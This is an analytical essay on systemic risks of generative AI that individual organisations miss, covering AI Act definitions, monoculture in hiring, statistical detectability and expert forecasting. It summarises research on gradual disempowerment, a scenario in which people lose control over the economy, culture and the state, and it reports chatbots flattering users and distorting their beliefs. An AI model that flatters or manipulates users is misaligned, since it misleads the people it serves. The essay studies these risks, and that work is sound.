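# Systemic risks of generative AI that single organisations do not see, and how they can be found

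## What a systemic risk is and how organisations look for risks

Generative AI means AI models that produce text, images, audio, video or code, and the agents built on them. A systemic risk of generative AI is a risk that widespread use of these models will harm a society, an economy or a sector. Organisations that use AI mostly check whether their own system gives wrong answers, leaks data or treats people unfairly. All of these checks can miss a systemic risk, because the harm builds up across many users and may be tiny or absent for any one of them.

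The tests in Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation* give a small example. In early 2026 the security firm asked Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, for a password 50 times, each time in a new conversation. Popular strength checkers rated one such password as excellent, at around 100 bits of entropy, which means that an attacker would need about 2 to the power of 100 guesses. But the 50 requests produced only 30 different passwords, and one of them came up 18 times. Going by that sample, two strangers who each asked once had about a one-in-eight chance of getting the same password, and neither could have discovered that risk by inspecting their own password.

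### Two meanings of the term

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of research with contributions from more than 100 experts, uses "systemic risk" in this sense. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, which includes most of the generative AI in use today. It describes systemic risks as those that "result from widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI", and its two main examples are effects on the labour market and on people's ability to make their own decisions. These risks depend on how many people use a model and for what, and can arise even if no single model is faulty.

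The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, uses a narrower meaning. Article 3(65), set out on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, limits the term to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such a risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other firms build on it. The EU amended other parts of Article 3 in 2026 but did not change this definition, as the adopted text from the Council of the EU (2026) shows.

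Which risks count as systemic depends on how the word "specific" is read. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguish three readings. If the word refers to a category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, many risks are excluded, because older models pose risks in the same categories. If it refers to a level of risk, a risk qualifies where the newest models make it markedly worse. The broadest reading covers any risk from a capability that the newest models have, even if lesser models have it too, which could include false statements and large-scale discrimination. Hacker and his co-authors would prefer this broad reading, but they conclude that the reading by level of risk prevails, because the Act links high-impact capabilities to benchmark results and computing power. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if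 its training took more than 10^25 operations.

A risk of the same size in old and new models is therefore not systemic in the legal sense, however large it is. The repeated passwords would probably fall outside the term, because Irregular found similar patterns in models from three developers, including the lighter Gemini 3 Flash, and attributed them to the way all language models choose their next word. Hacker and colleagues point out that a leading model can also stop being a source of systemic risk in law because a better one has come out, even if people go on using it as before. They accept that lesser models should be spared the Act's duties, since a clear cut-off protects small firms and lets regulators concentrate their effort. But they object to putting the cut-off into the definition of the risk itself, which implies that lesser models cannot cause one. They think the EU did better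 in its Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, where companies must assess systemic risks themselves if they reach at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

In finance, where the term has its longest history, a systemic risk is the risk that a whole system breaks down, as when one bank's failure causes others to fail. Some AI failures could take that form, but many of the harms that scholars call systemic risks develop more slowly and involve no sudden collapse.

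### Harm to persons and harm to society

In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm, using a biased facial recognition system as an example. A person of colour suffers individual harm when the system leads to discrimination against them. Collective harm is the sum of this harm across all the people of colour whom the system scans, who may have only their skin colour in common. The system also causes societal harm because it damages everyone's interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, including the interest of people it never scans. Hacker and colleagues draw a similar distinction between "simple aggregation" and "collective harms", but their collective harm is close to what Smuha calls societal harm.

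An investigator with enough records could in principle discover collective harm by adding up cases. That method does not measure equality before the law or trust in elections, so the investigator would need another way to assess those.

Smuha also explains why people seldom notice or contest such harms. AI systems are opaque, so victims may not know of the harm and can hardly prove its cause. Those who do know may have lost too little to justify the expense of a challenge. Some may even have consented to the practice because they gain from it, which weakens the position of others whom it hurts. The damage to society tends to appear long after the use that caused it, and it usually takes many repetitions by many parties, none of whom feels responsible for the total. Smuha finds this problem of "many hands" at three levels: among the components of a system, among the staff of an organisation,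 and among all the organisations that deploy the same application. She considers it virtually impossible to identify the cause at the third level.

That last judgement may be too pessimistic. Smuha based it on three worked examples, not on failed attempts at measurement, and she wrote before ChatGPT was released. Her comparison with pollution also gives some reason to doubt it. A single discharge into a river can be fairly harmless, and the damage appears late and comes from many sources, yet environmental agencies learned to track it. An oil spill is, however, easier to measure than a decline in the rule of law.

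Other scholars report the same difficulty in recognising harm. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) identifies 50 sources of systemic risk and 13 categories, including democracy, discrimination, the economy, information, the concentration of power, and harm to animals. It adopts the AI Act's definition of systemic risk but applies it loosely, to large-scale societal risks in general. The taxonomy is based on a review of 86 documents. To select them, three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts of 1,452 documents from three academic databases, settled disagreements by discussion, and checked 112 documents thoroughly.

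Several of the 50 sources of risk have little to do with a model's capabilities. One is the challenge of "perceiving, measuring, and recognizing harm", since harm from AI often appears subtly or over a long time. Another is that the complexity of the systems makes a causal link hard to demonstrate, and a third is that harm may come from components interacting, with no way to tell which was at fault. Failing to notice harm adds to the risk when harms accumulate, because nobody corrects them in the meantime. Uuk and colleagues conclude by comparing systemic risks to climate change, saying that they are usually cumulative effects rather than one-off incidents.

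The team that built the taxonomy acknowledges its limits. They read the 86 documents quickly for this first version, a significant portion of the documents had not been peer reviewed, and the team recorded what academics had written without judging whether it was plausible. A review of this kind gives a good picture of what scholars already worried about in 2024, but it cannot include a risk that none of them had described.

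### How an employer looks for risks

Suppose an employer uses a language model to read and rank job applications. Under the AI Act, the employer is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk, as DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus* explains. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the July 2026 amendment postponed the resulting duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A careful employer would take roughly the following steps anyway. Bengio and colleagues classify testing and scoring as risk analysis, not risk identification, but in practice the two overlap because a test often reveals a hazard that nobody had listed.

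The employer first decides what its assessment will cover. The obvious choice is the system's intended purpose, which under the Act the supplier specifies in its instructions and sales material. Here, that purpose is to rank applicants for this employer's vacancies. The assessment then covers the model, the prompts, the recruiters who read the ranking and the people who applied. It excludes other employers that have bought the same model and whatever happens to rejected applicants next. The employer has no authority over either and usually has no data on them.

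The employer next lists uses and hazards. It can start from a published taxonomy, ask recruiters and applicants what worries them, or work through how a particular failure might happen (threat modelling). The list might include a model that marks people down for career gaps, or an applicant who hides instructions to the model in the document. The European Commission page on Article 3 also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use contrary to the intended purpose. The definition mentions interaction with other AI systems, which might prompt a conscientious employer to look beyond its own organisation, but it does not cover ten employers that screen with the same model exactly as the supplier instructs.

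The employer then tests the model. It can run last year's applications through it, swap the names, compare how often men and women reach the shortlist, and hire an outside auditor to repeat the tests. Even good results cover only the people who applied to this employer. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), which uses data on screening models from the vendor pymetrics, is the first study with real algorithmic outcomes for the same applicant at several employers. Forty-two of the models served more than one company, so an applicant rejected by one company was automatically rejected by any other that used the same model. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were screened out of all ten.

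The 4% alone is weak evidence, since some people will fail ten times by bad luck or for good reason. It is stronger evidence when compared with the largest earlier study of hiring decisions, which covered 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 firms. In that study, the share of applicants whom every employer turned down was very close to what independent decisions would produce. The pymetrics models are not generative AI, so the finding does not show that language models lead every employer to reject the same people. But it shows that an employer can test its own screening thoroughly and still have no way to see this pattern.

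Organisations then score the risks they have identified. The Act treats risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and many organisations plot the two on a matrix. Our employer might score a wrong rejection as "possible" and "minor", reasoning that a good candidate will find work elsewhere. But her chances depend on how other employers screen applicants. If they all use the same model, the harm should be scored as "severe", and the employer's score is wrong even though it made no mistake about its own system.

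Last, the employer logs incidents. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death and serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination would be included, but someone has to recognise it first, and a rejected applicant learns nothing about the other people who were rejected. Public logs also depend on someone noticing the problem. OECD's *AI-Generated Passwords Found Predictable and Insecure, Experts Warn* (2026), an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, is based on Irregular's research rather than on a reported break-in.

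Some of the tools that Bengio and colleagues catalogue, such as scenario planning and the analysis of whole systems, could be used to look for risks beyond a single organisation. But an employer has little reason to pay for this work. Bengio and colleagues observe that private firms have weaker incentives to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to a source, and that competition makes the extra effort even more costly.

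### What "unseen" can mean

A risk may go unseen because nobody has thought of it. Bengio and colleagues refer to "unknown unknowns" and say it is hard to predict whether present safeguards would hold against them. Checklists don't help find these risks because people compile checklists from risks they already know, and nobody can say how many unknown risks there are.

Other risks are well known, but nobody measures them. The hiring risk was one of these for years. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) recounts that by 2021 scholars were describing the worry that one shared algorithm could lock the same person out of a whole market. Data on applicants across employers came out five years later. Anyone who understood how language models work could have guessed at the password weakness, and measuring it took only 50 prompts. In discussing AI's effects on human autonomy, Bengio and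 colleagues describe how a loss of decision-making skill in many individuals might add up and weaken institutions. They call this possibility highly speculative and note that researchers lack empirical methods to detect such aggregate effects.

In other cases, the figures exist but nobody has traced them to AI. Early labour market evidence in the same survey shows no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for junior workers in exposed occupations such as writing. A statistician can see that fewer young writers have work, but needs a separate argument to show that the cause is AI rather than a weak economy or a change in what publishers want. Researchers call that argument attribution. This kind of risk is easy to overlook because a number is available and somebody is already watching it.

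Public authorities then face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", because AI changes faster than evidence about its effects arrives. Lawmakers who act on thin evidence may lock in ineffective or harmful rules, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, society may suffer the harm in the meantime. The dilemma is sharper for systemic risks than for most others, because a harm that arises only with widespread use does not occur in one firm's pilot. Much of the direct evidence for such a harm can only come after it has occurred.

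How hard the choice is depends a good deal on how much harm an unnecessary precaution would do. Irregular advises people to stop using passwords generated by a language model, and asks developers to direct their coding agents to proper password generators. If the danger turned out to be exaggerated, hardly anyone would have lost anything by following that advice. By contrast, a rule that forced employers to screen applicants with different models could push some of them towards worse models, with more wrong rejections at each firm. A legislator in 2021 would also have had to impose it without any dataset that followed an applicant from one employer to the next.

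## Theory: why each organisation's own checks can look clean

An organisation can run careful checks and still miss a systemic risk, for any of three reasons. It may lack the data, because the harm shows up only in records that other organisations hold. It may have data but be unable to draw the right conclusion, because the effect is too small or there is nothing to compare it with. Or it may have no reason to look, because other people would bear most of the harm. These obstacles need different remedies. For instance, shared records help an organisation that lacks data, but not one that has no reason to look at them.

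### Effects too small to detect

Suppose a chatbot leads some of its users to misunderstand how to take a medicine, raising the share of people who make this mistake in a year from 1% to 1.02%. A company could look for the effect by comparing people who use the chatbot with people who do not. To decide how many people it needs, it could use the rule of thumb n ≈ 16σ²/δ², which *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared* (Lehr, 1992) recommends memorising. Here n is the number of people in each group, σ² is the variance of the outcome and δ is the difference the test should detect. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) describe the rule as widely adopted in academia and industry. For a yes-or-no outcome the variance is p(1−p), where p is the average of the two rates, so the rule becomes n ≈ 16p(1−p)/δ².

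The 16 follows from two conventional choices. The test should give a false alarm no more than 5% of the time, which corresponds to 1.96 standard errors, and it should catch a real effect 80% of the time, which adds another 0.84. The sum is 2.8, and its square is 7.84. Both groups contribute random noise, so this is doubled to 15.7, which rounds to 16.

In the medicine example, p(1−p) is almost exactly 0.01 and δ is 0.0002, so the company needs about four million people in each group. By the same rule, the online *Binary outcome sample size calculator* gives only 64 people per group for telling a rate of 10% from one of 30%. The rule divides by the square of the difference, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Yet among a billion users, the same 0.02 percentage points would mean 200,000 more people making the mistake every year.

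A deployer with 50,000 customers, split into two equal groups, could reliably detect only a rise from 1% to about 1.27%, an effect more than 13 times as large. If it tested for the smaller effect anyway, it would get a statistically significant result about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if the chatbot were harmless. A clean result would therefore be almost no evidence that the chatbot is harmless.

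Pooling data would help, but it would take 160 such deployers to reach eight million people, and all of them would have to record the mistake in the same way. A large developer has enough users alone, but it normally compares two versions of its product rather than users with non-users. It also cannot see what people do with their tablets. The rule also holds only if chance alone decides who is in which group. If people choose whether to use the chatbot, small differences in age or health could easily produce a gap of 0.02 points in either direction, and a larger sample would not remove it.

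### Errors that organisations share

Ten employers might each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use one screening model that gives an applicant the same result each time, the chance is one in five. Among a million good applicants who apply to all ten, the shared model would shut out 200,000 from every employer, while independent errors would probably shut out nobody.

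Each employer's own audit would show 20% in both cases, and the average applicant is wrongly rejected two times out of ten in both. The cases differ only in how the rejections are distributed across applicants, which can be seen only in data that span employers, such as the pymetrics records. In practice an employer would struggle to establish even the 20%, because it learns how well the people it hires perform but not how the people it rejected would have performed.

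Complete independence is not a realistic baseline, since human recruiters share biases too. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* cites evidence that they tend to overrate physically attractive candidates and underrate those with a non-native accent. Even a correlation of 0.1 between any two employers' errors raises the chance that all ten reject a good applicant from one in ten million to roughly one in 6,000. (The second figure comes from the beta-binomial model, which gives each applicant a personal chance of rejection that is the same at every employer.) The shared screen is still far worse, but applicants would not have had ten independent chances without it.

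A short derivation shows why adding more decision-makers does not solve the problem. Suppose that N decision-makers estimate the same quantity, that each one's error has variance σ², and that any two errors have correlation ρ, so that their covariance is ρσ². The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by N². There are N variances and N(N−1) covariances, which gives:

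[Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[(1−ρ)/N + ρ]

The term (1−ρ)/N shrinks towards zero as N grows, because mistakes peculiar to one decision-maker tend to cancel out. The other term, ρ, does not depend on N. It reflects the mistakes that decision-makers share, perhaps because developers trained their models on the same incomplete data, and averaging does not remove them. With a correlation of 0.3, averaging over ten decision-makers reduces the variance to 37% of σ². Averaging over a thousand reduces it only to just above 30%, about the same as averaging over three or four independent decision-makers.

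Researchers can estimate ρ by giving several models the same questions. An organisation with only its own records cannot estimate it, because the variance of its errors is σ² whatever their correlation with others' errors.

In hiring, however, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* points out that if the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people end up without a job whether or not employers share an algorithm. In the ten-employer example, everyone who clears a fixed bar gets through, so there would have to be more openings when errors are independent. Consider a case where two firms each hire one of three candidates and every ranking is equally likely. A given candidate is left without a job in two of the six possible cases if the firms share a ranking, and in 12 of 36 if they rank separately, which is a third either way. Sharing an algorithm may still change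 who is left without work. It could also make discrimination easier to find, since an investigator would have one algorithm to examine instead of the interplay of many.

This is a good answer to the claim that shared screening creates unemployment. It applies less well to uses without a fixed number of places to fill. If ten clinics consult the same language model and it overlooks the same rare disease, no other patient gets a correct diagnosis in exchange.

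### When the better tool leaves everyone worse off

So far the shared tool has been no more accurate than what it replaced. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that firms can lose even when the shared tool is more accurate. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, using imperfect rankings of the candidates' value. Each firm can use its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. Social welfare is the total value of the two people hired.

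A stands for the algorithm and H for a human evaluator. U(A) and U(H) are the expected values of the hire for the firm that goes first, using each method. U(AH) is the expected value for the second firm when the first used the algorithm and the second used a human, and U(AA) and U(HH) follow the same pattern. Each firm is equally likely to go first or second, so it judges a method by adding the method's expected values in the two positions.

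If the algorithm is exactly as accurate as the humans, the second firm prefers a human evaluator under the model's assumptions, so U(AH) is greater than U(AA). With the algorithm, it would have to take the second-ranked candidate because the first firm has already hired the top one. With a human's separate ranking, it can usually hire the top-ranked candidate, who is better on average.

As the algorithm becomes more accurate, a firm whose rival uses it at some point becomes indifferent between the two methods, so that U(A) + U(AA) = U(H) + U(AH). The left side is also total welfare when both firms use the algorithm. If both used human evaluators, total welfare would be U(H) + U(HH), which is larger than the right side because a less accurate rival is less likely to have taken the best person. Two human evaluators therefore produce better hires in total than the shared algorithm does. If the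 algorithm then becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers it whatever the other does, although both would still be better off if neither used it.

Each firm could run a perfect trial and correctly find that the algorithm chooses better than its recruiters and that giving it up would lead to worse hires. The loss would show only in a comparison with a market where nobody uses the algorithm, which no firm can create on its own. Kleinberg and Raghavan say that the effects may be hard to notice even while they occur, because no sudden shock draws attention to them.

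The losses in the worked examples are small. In one case with three candidates, welfare is about 4% lower with the algorithm than with human evaluators. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. The result also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. It always holds in the Mallows model, a standard description of ranking errors, but in the Plackett-Luce model, another standard description, sharing a ranking does no damage.

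Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, extended the model to any number of firms and sources of advice. (This is Robert Kleinberg; the earlier model is by Jon Kleinberg.) They proved that when firms choose freely, the total value of their hires is at least half of the best achievable total. They call this reassuring, though losing half would be enormous in any real labour market. The proof also requires that every source be more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. The possible loss is unlimited if there is no limit on how far a source can break this condition. The sort of screen that most worries critics of monoculture does break it, by consistently ranking better candidates from one group below worse candidates from another.

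Raghavan and the philosopher Brian Hedden later concluded in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that monoculture is less of a problem than its opponents suppose. One of their arguments is that a single algorithm can combine the information of many. They simulated a hiring market with 1,000 candidates and compared separate estimates, one ordinary shared estimate, and a shared estimate that averaged all the separate ones. The averaged estimate produced the best hires, the separate estimates did almost as well, and the ordinary shared estimate did worst. They concede that combining estimates this way may be impractical, since somebody would still have to produce all the separate ones.

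They think perhaps the most compelling objection to a shared algorithm is that it explores too little. An algorithm learns only from the options that people choose, so a good candidate whom it underrates at the start gets no chance to prove it wrong. Several separate algorithms would make different choices and collectively learn more. In simulated hiring over 200 rounds, separate algorithms did better than an ordinary shared one, though again a pooled one could match or beat them. Large platforms already show some lower-rated options deliberately, which weakens the objection. But where it applies, the fault stays hidden, because an algorithm gathers no evidence that it was wrong about an option it never tries.

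### Spillovers and the lack of a reason to look

Even a well-run experiment can miss a spillover, which is an effect on people who did not choose to use AI. Suppose that half the people on a job board start writing applications with a language model. They send so many that employers stop reading most applications, and the share that get a reply falls from 10% to 6% for users and non-users alike. A comparison of the two groups would show the same reply rate in both, and so no effect. To detect the fall, an investigator would have to compare job boards where AI use is high with job boards where it is low. The supplier of one writing tool does not have the data to do this and has little motive to try.

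A company can lack a financial motive to study a risk even when the study would benefit society as a whole. Suppose a study would cost a company €1 million and prevent €100 million of harm, of which the company and its customers would bear a thousandth. The company would be spending €1 million to save itself and its customers €100,000. It might also discover something that exposes it to lawsuits.

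Earlier disasters suggest that incentives can lead organisations to disregard warnings they already have. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on research into accidents in aviation, nuclear power, medicine and finance, and rejects the common idea that such accidents were unforeseeable. (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy.) Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had warned repeatedly against launching in the cold, but pressure at NASA and its contractor overrode the warnings. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department's own stress test showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank. The department then changed the assumptions in its model, and about two and a half years later the bank collapsed after selling bonds at a loss.

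Kroll and colleagues also describe a calculation error that matches the ten-employer example. Organisations often multiply the small failure probabilities of separate components, get a tiny number and dismiss the risk. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. A system can also fail when every component works. In Kroll and colleagues' account of Chernobyl, investigators found no specific part that had failed, and the accident arose from interactions between parts that behaved as their designers had imagined. Boeing assured regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX was safe because it had performed well in a military tanker. The subsystem worked differently in the new aircraft, Boeing did not tell pilots about key differences, and fatal crashes followed.

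Their clearest AI example is a model that American health providers used to pick out patients who needed additional care. Its developers were worried about bias, but they used past spending as a measure of medical need. Black patients in the United States incur lower costs than equally ill white patients, so the model underestimated how ill Black patients were. Checking its predictions of spending would not have exposed the problem.

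These cases cannot show how often an ignored warning leads to disaster, because they are famous for ending badly and nobody has counted the organisations that ignored similar warnings and came to no harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA had grown used to small irregularities before the Challenger disaster because they had no visible consequences, a process she called the "normalization of deviance". The explosion was obvious without statistics, and it forced an inquiry. The outlook for AI is worse in this respect, because a diffuse harm may never have a visible consequence that would break such a habit.

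### Harm that arrives late

A company typically tests a new AI system for weeks or months, but some effects take years to appear. A firm that gives its junior staff's work to a model will not run short of experienced people until those juniors would have become senior. If use grows during the delay, people see less harm than is already on its way. With a delay of three years and use that doubles every year, eight times as many people are using the system when the first effects appear as at the start.

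The British scholar David Collingridge described the resulting problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. Once the effects are clear, people and firms have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

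Recent experience with AI supports the part about foresight. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note that most observers did not foresee chatbots' harmful flattery of their users or the "AI psychosis" linked to it, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened. They add that a 2021 forecast by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo was strikingly accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects.

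Changing course can become difficult early on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that once people expect AI to take over a task, firms and workers have less reason to invest in learning it. The skills may then decline before AI can replace them, leaving fewer people to teach them when they are needed again.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. A hospital that keeps its staff in practice can stop using a diagnostic model more easily than one that has let their skills lapse. His dilemma is also less severe where investigators can test the cause of a harm without waiting for its effects. For example, they can measure whether two screening models make the same mistakes before any employer buys either one, though they cannot measure in advance how people will change their lives around a chatbot.

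### Slow accumulation: two opposing views

Kulveit and colleagues describe an extreme form of unnoticed harm, which they call gradual disempowerment. They argue that people could permanently lose control over the economy, culture and the state through small, sensible steps, without any AI system seizing power.

They start from the claim that societies serve human interests fairly well partly because they need people to function. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. If AI systems came to do most of the work, all governments and firms might come to depend on people less and listen to them less, and votes and purchases would lose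 much of their influence.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would be hard to stop, because firms that insist on close human oversight would lose business to those that do not. It could also be hard to notice, because the usual statistics might look excellent, with rapid growth, less crime and better public services. Remedies could move the problem elsewhere. If the state paid an income to people whom AI had replaced, they could still buy what they need, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. Throughout, each system could be doing exactly what its owner wanted, so no single organisation would necessarily see a malfunction.

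*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same concern about armed forces, where humans might lose control in steps too subtle to detect until commanders have already ceded their authority. It suggests that studies that follow the same institutions over time might give warning, but adds that researchers first need a formal definition of what they are looking for.

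Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) are far calmer in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products, the decision to adopt them and their spread through the economy. Because the later stages depend on people, organisations and laws, they expect AI's large social effects to take decades, as electricity's did. In their view, AI's benefits and harms arise when people use it, which leaves many opportunities to intervene along the way.

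This position is compatible with rapid technical progress, because it concerns how quickly organisations change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and still regard human and organisational change as the bottleneck (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, November 2026). Slow diffusion gives society time but does not ensure that anyone uses it. Kapoor and colleagues also call for serious reform of institutions and describe resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from harm, as the most neglected defence today.

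There is some evidence that deep change has been slow. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan cited older figures that put generative AI use at about 40% of American adults, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In September 2026, *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (Lambert, 2026) still called AI "a rounding error in everyday life". But a diffuse harm only requires many people to use AI a little. The 200,000 additional medicine mistakes came from a tiny effect on each of a billion people. Slow change also doesn't show which of the two views is right, since gradual disempowerment is slow by definition. *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly objects that a gradual arrival does not show AI to be continuous with earlier technologies.

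A harm can be harder to detect when it grows slowly. If the rise from 1% to 1.02% took ten years instead of one, the yearly change would be a tenth as large. By the sample-size rule, comparing one year with the next would then require a hundred times as many people, or about 400 million in each group. Comparing the tenth year with the first would bring the number back to four million, but someone would need to have recorded the rate at the start and kept the same definition throughout. Other changes over the decade would also make it hard to attribute the difference to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore also depends on someone taking good measurements early.

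Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the case for gradual disempowerment includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down. People form movements, strike, vote and sometimes reject a technology, and their expectations alone can provoke a conflict long before the technology is capable of what they fear. The criticism is fair, because the case describes a society that slides towards catastrophe almost without resistance. But it is not a complete answer, because people resist what they perceive, and Kulveit and colleagues' central claim is that prosperity would hide their loss of influence.

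*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) partly tests the original argument, which two of its co-authors helped to make. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the model might distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Severe potential for distorting beliefs was the most common severe form, but appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Even a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 10,000 such cases in every 100 million conversations. Among conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed in that time.

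Users also rated these conversations more favourably than average, so a developer that judged its model by customer satisfaction would see the problem as a success. But the research concerns individuals in single conversations, and a chatbot can mislead a person without humanity losing any influence over its institutions. More direct indicators of that loss would be the ones Kulveit and colleagues begin with, the shares of the economy that go to labour and consumer spending. A steady fall in labour's share while output grew would fit their account, although trade, market power or tax policy could also cause this.

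## Expert forecasts, scenarios and surveys

Someone has to guess what to measure before they can measure a harm early. Expert panels, forecasts, scenarios and surveys produce such guesses without data from AI systems in use. They can therefore provide a warning long before the harm appears in statistics, but the warning remains an opinion until somebody checks it.

### Asking a panel of experts

In the Delphi method, researchers question a panel of experts several times and keep their answers anonymous, so that the experts can weigh each other's arguments without being swayed by reputation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare 24 risks with the help of 272 experts from 37 countries. In September 2025, each expert rated the risks in their own field by spreading 100 percentage points over five levels of harm,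 from negligible to catastrophic. In October, the researchers shared the distribution of answers and the anonymous reasons behind them, and the experts could revise their own answers. The researchers repeated this in November with the second-round results.

Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. That is good retention for this method, since *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) cites reports of studies that lost more than 90% of their participants.

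"Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing such harm by 2030 if governments and organisations carried on as they were. AI with dangerous capabilities came highest, at 21.5%. The experts thought this would fall to 12% if everyone took cost-effective precautions. Even then, five risks stayed above 10%, three of them systemic: environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. One expert argued that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, and that technical fixes alone would hardly change this.

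The panel may still have underrated slow harms. Saeri and colleagues warn that people may find it easier to picture a catastrophic attack than a catastrophic result of gradual social change. A loss of $100 for each of a billion people would reach the $100 billion threshold, but few people would think of it when asked to imagine a catastrophe. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th for severity but eighth when the experts chose the three risks that worried them most.

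A Delphi panel can look for disagreement rather than consensus. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes a two-round "Policy Delphi" held in mid-2024 with 29 European experts. The first round looked for the issues on which they disagreed most. This may suit unseen risks better than seeking consensus, because a risk that only two experts take seriously almost disappears when answers are averaged.

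### Forecasts with scores

A forecaster gives the probability that a precisely defined event will happen by a fixed date. Afterwards, anyone can score the forecast. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is:

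q(1−p)² + (1−q)p² = (p−q)² + q(1−q)

This is lowest when p equals q, so forecasters do best by stating what they really believe.

Bengio and colleagues describe a pilot study on the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, while superforecasters, who are skilled generalists, gave 8%. A single outcome would be weak evidence of which group had the better judgement. If such events happened 8% of the time, it would take about 80 independent questions before the superforecasters' lead was too large to attribute to luck. If they happened 20% of the time, the experts would need about 180.

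Society-wide harms seldom provide many separate questions to forecast, and each question needs an agreed measure. Bengio and colleagues report a median forecast that AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030, which statisticians will be able to check. Nobody could score a forecast that people will lose some of their judgement, because no agency publishes a figure for judgement. The other forecasts they cite from the same survey are about scores on mathematics problems and the spread of self-driving vehicles, not harm to people.

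Scored forecasts could show whether expert panels exaggerate. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts have no track record of accurate prediction, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. But they found the panel's averages broadly consistent with forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. This is a loose test, since estimates of 2% and 20% would count as consistent.

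### Stories about the future

A scenario describes how events might unfold, usually without giving a probability. The OECD prepared four for Bengio and colleagues, in which AI progress up to 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each has a historical parallel. Stalled progress, for instance, would resemble the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off. The OECD considered all four plausible, though the advances of 2026 have made the stalled scenario look out of date. Governments can use the scenarios to test whether their plans would work at different speeds of change, but the scenarios do not identify the harms that could result.

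In August and September 2023, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023, *Anticipating Impacts*) had 156 EU residents each write a story of about 300 words on how generative AI might damage the news environment within five years. A third took part as ordinary news consumers, a third had worked in journalism, marketing or creative writing, and a third worked in information technology. The researchers blocked pasting to discourage the use of chatbots. They removed 20 stories that were off topic and 17 that a chatbot might have written, which left 119.

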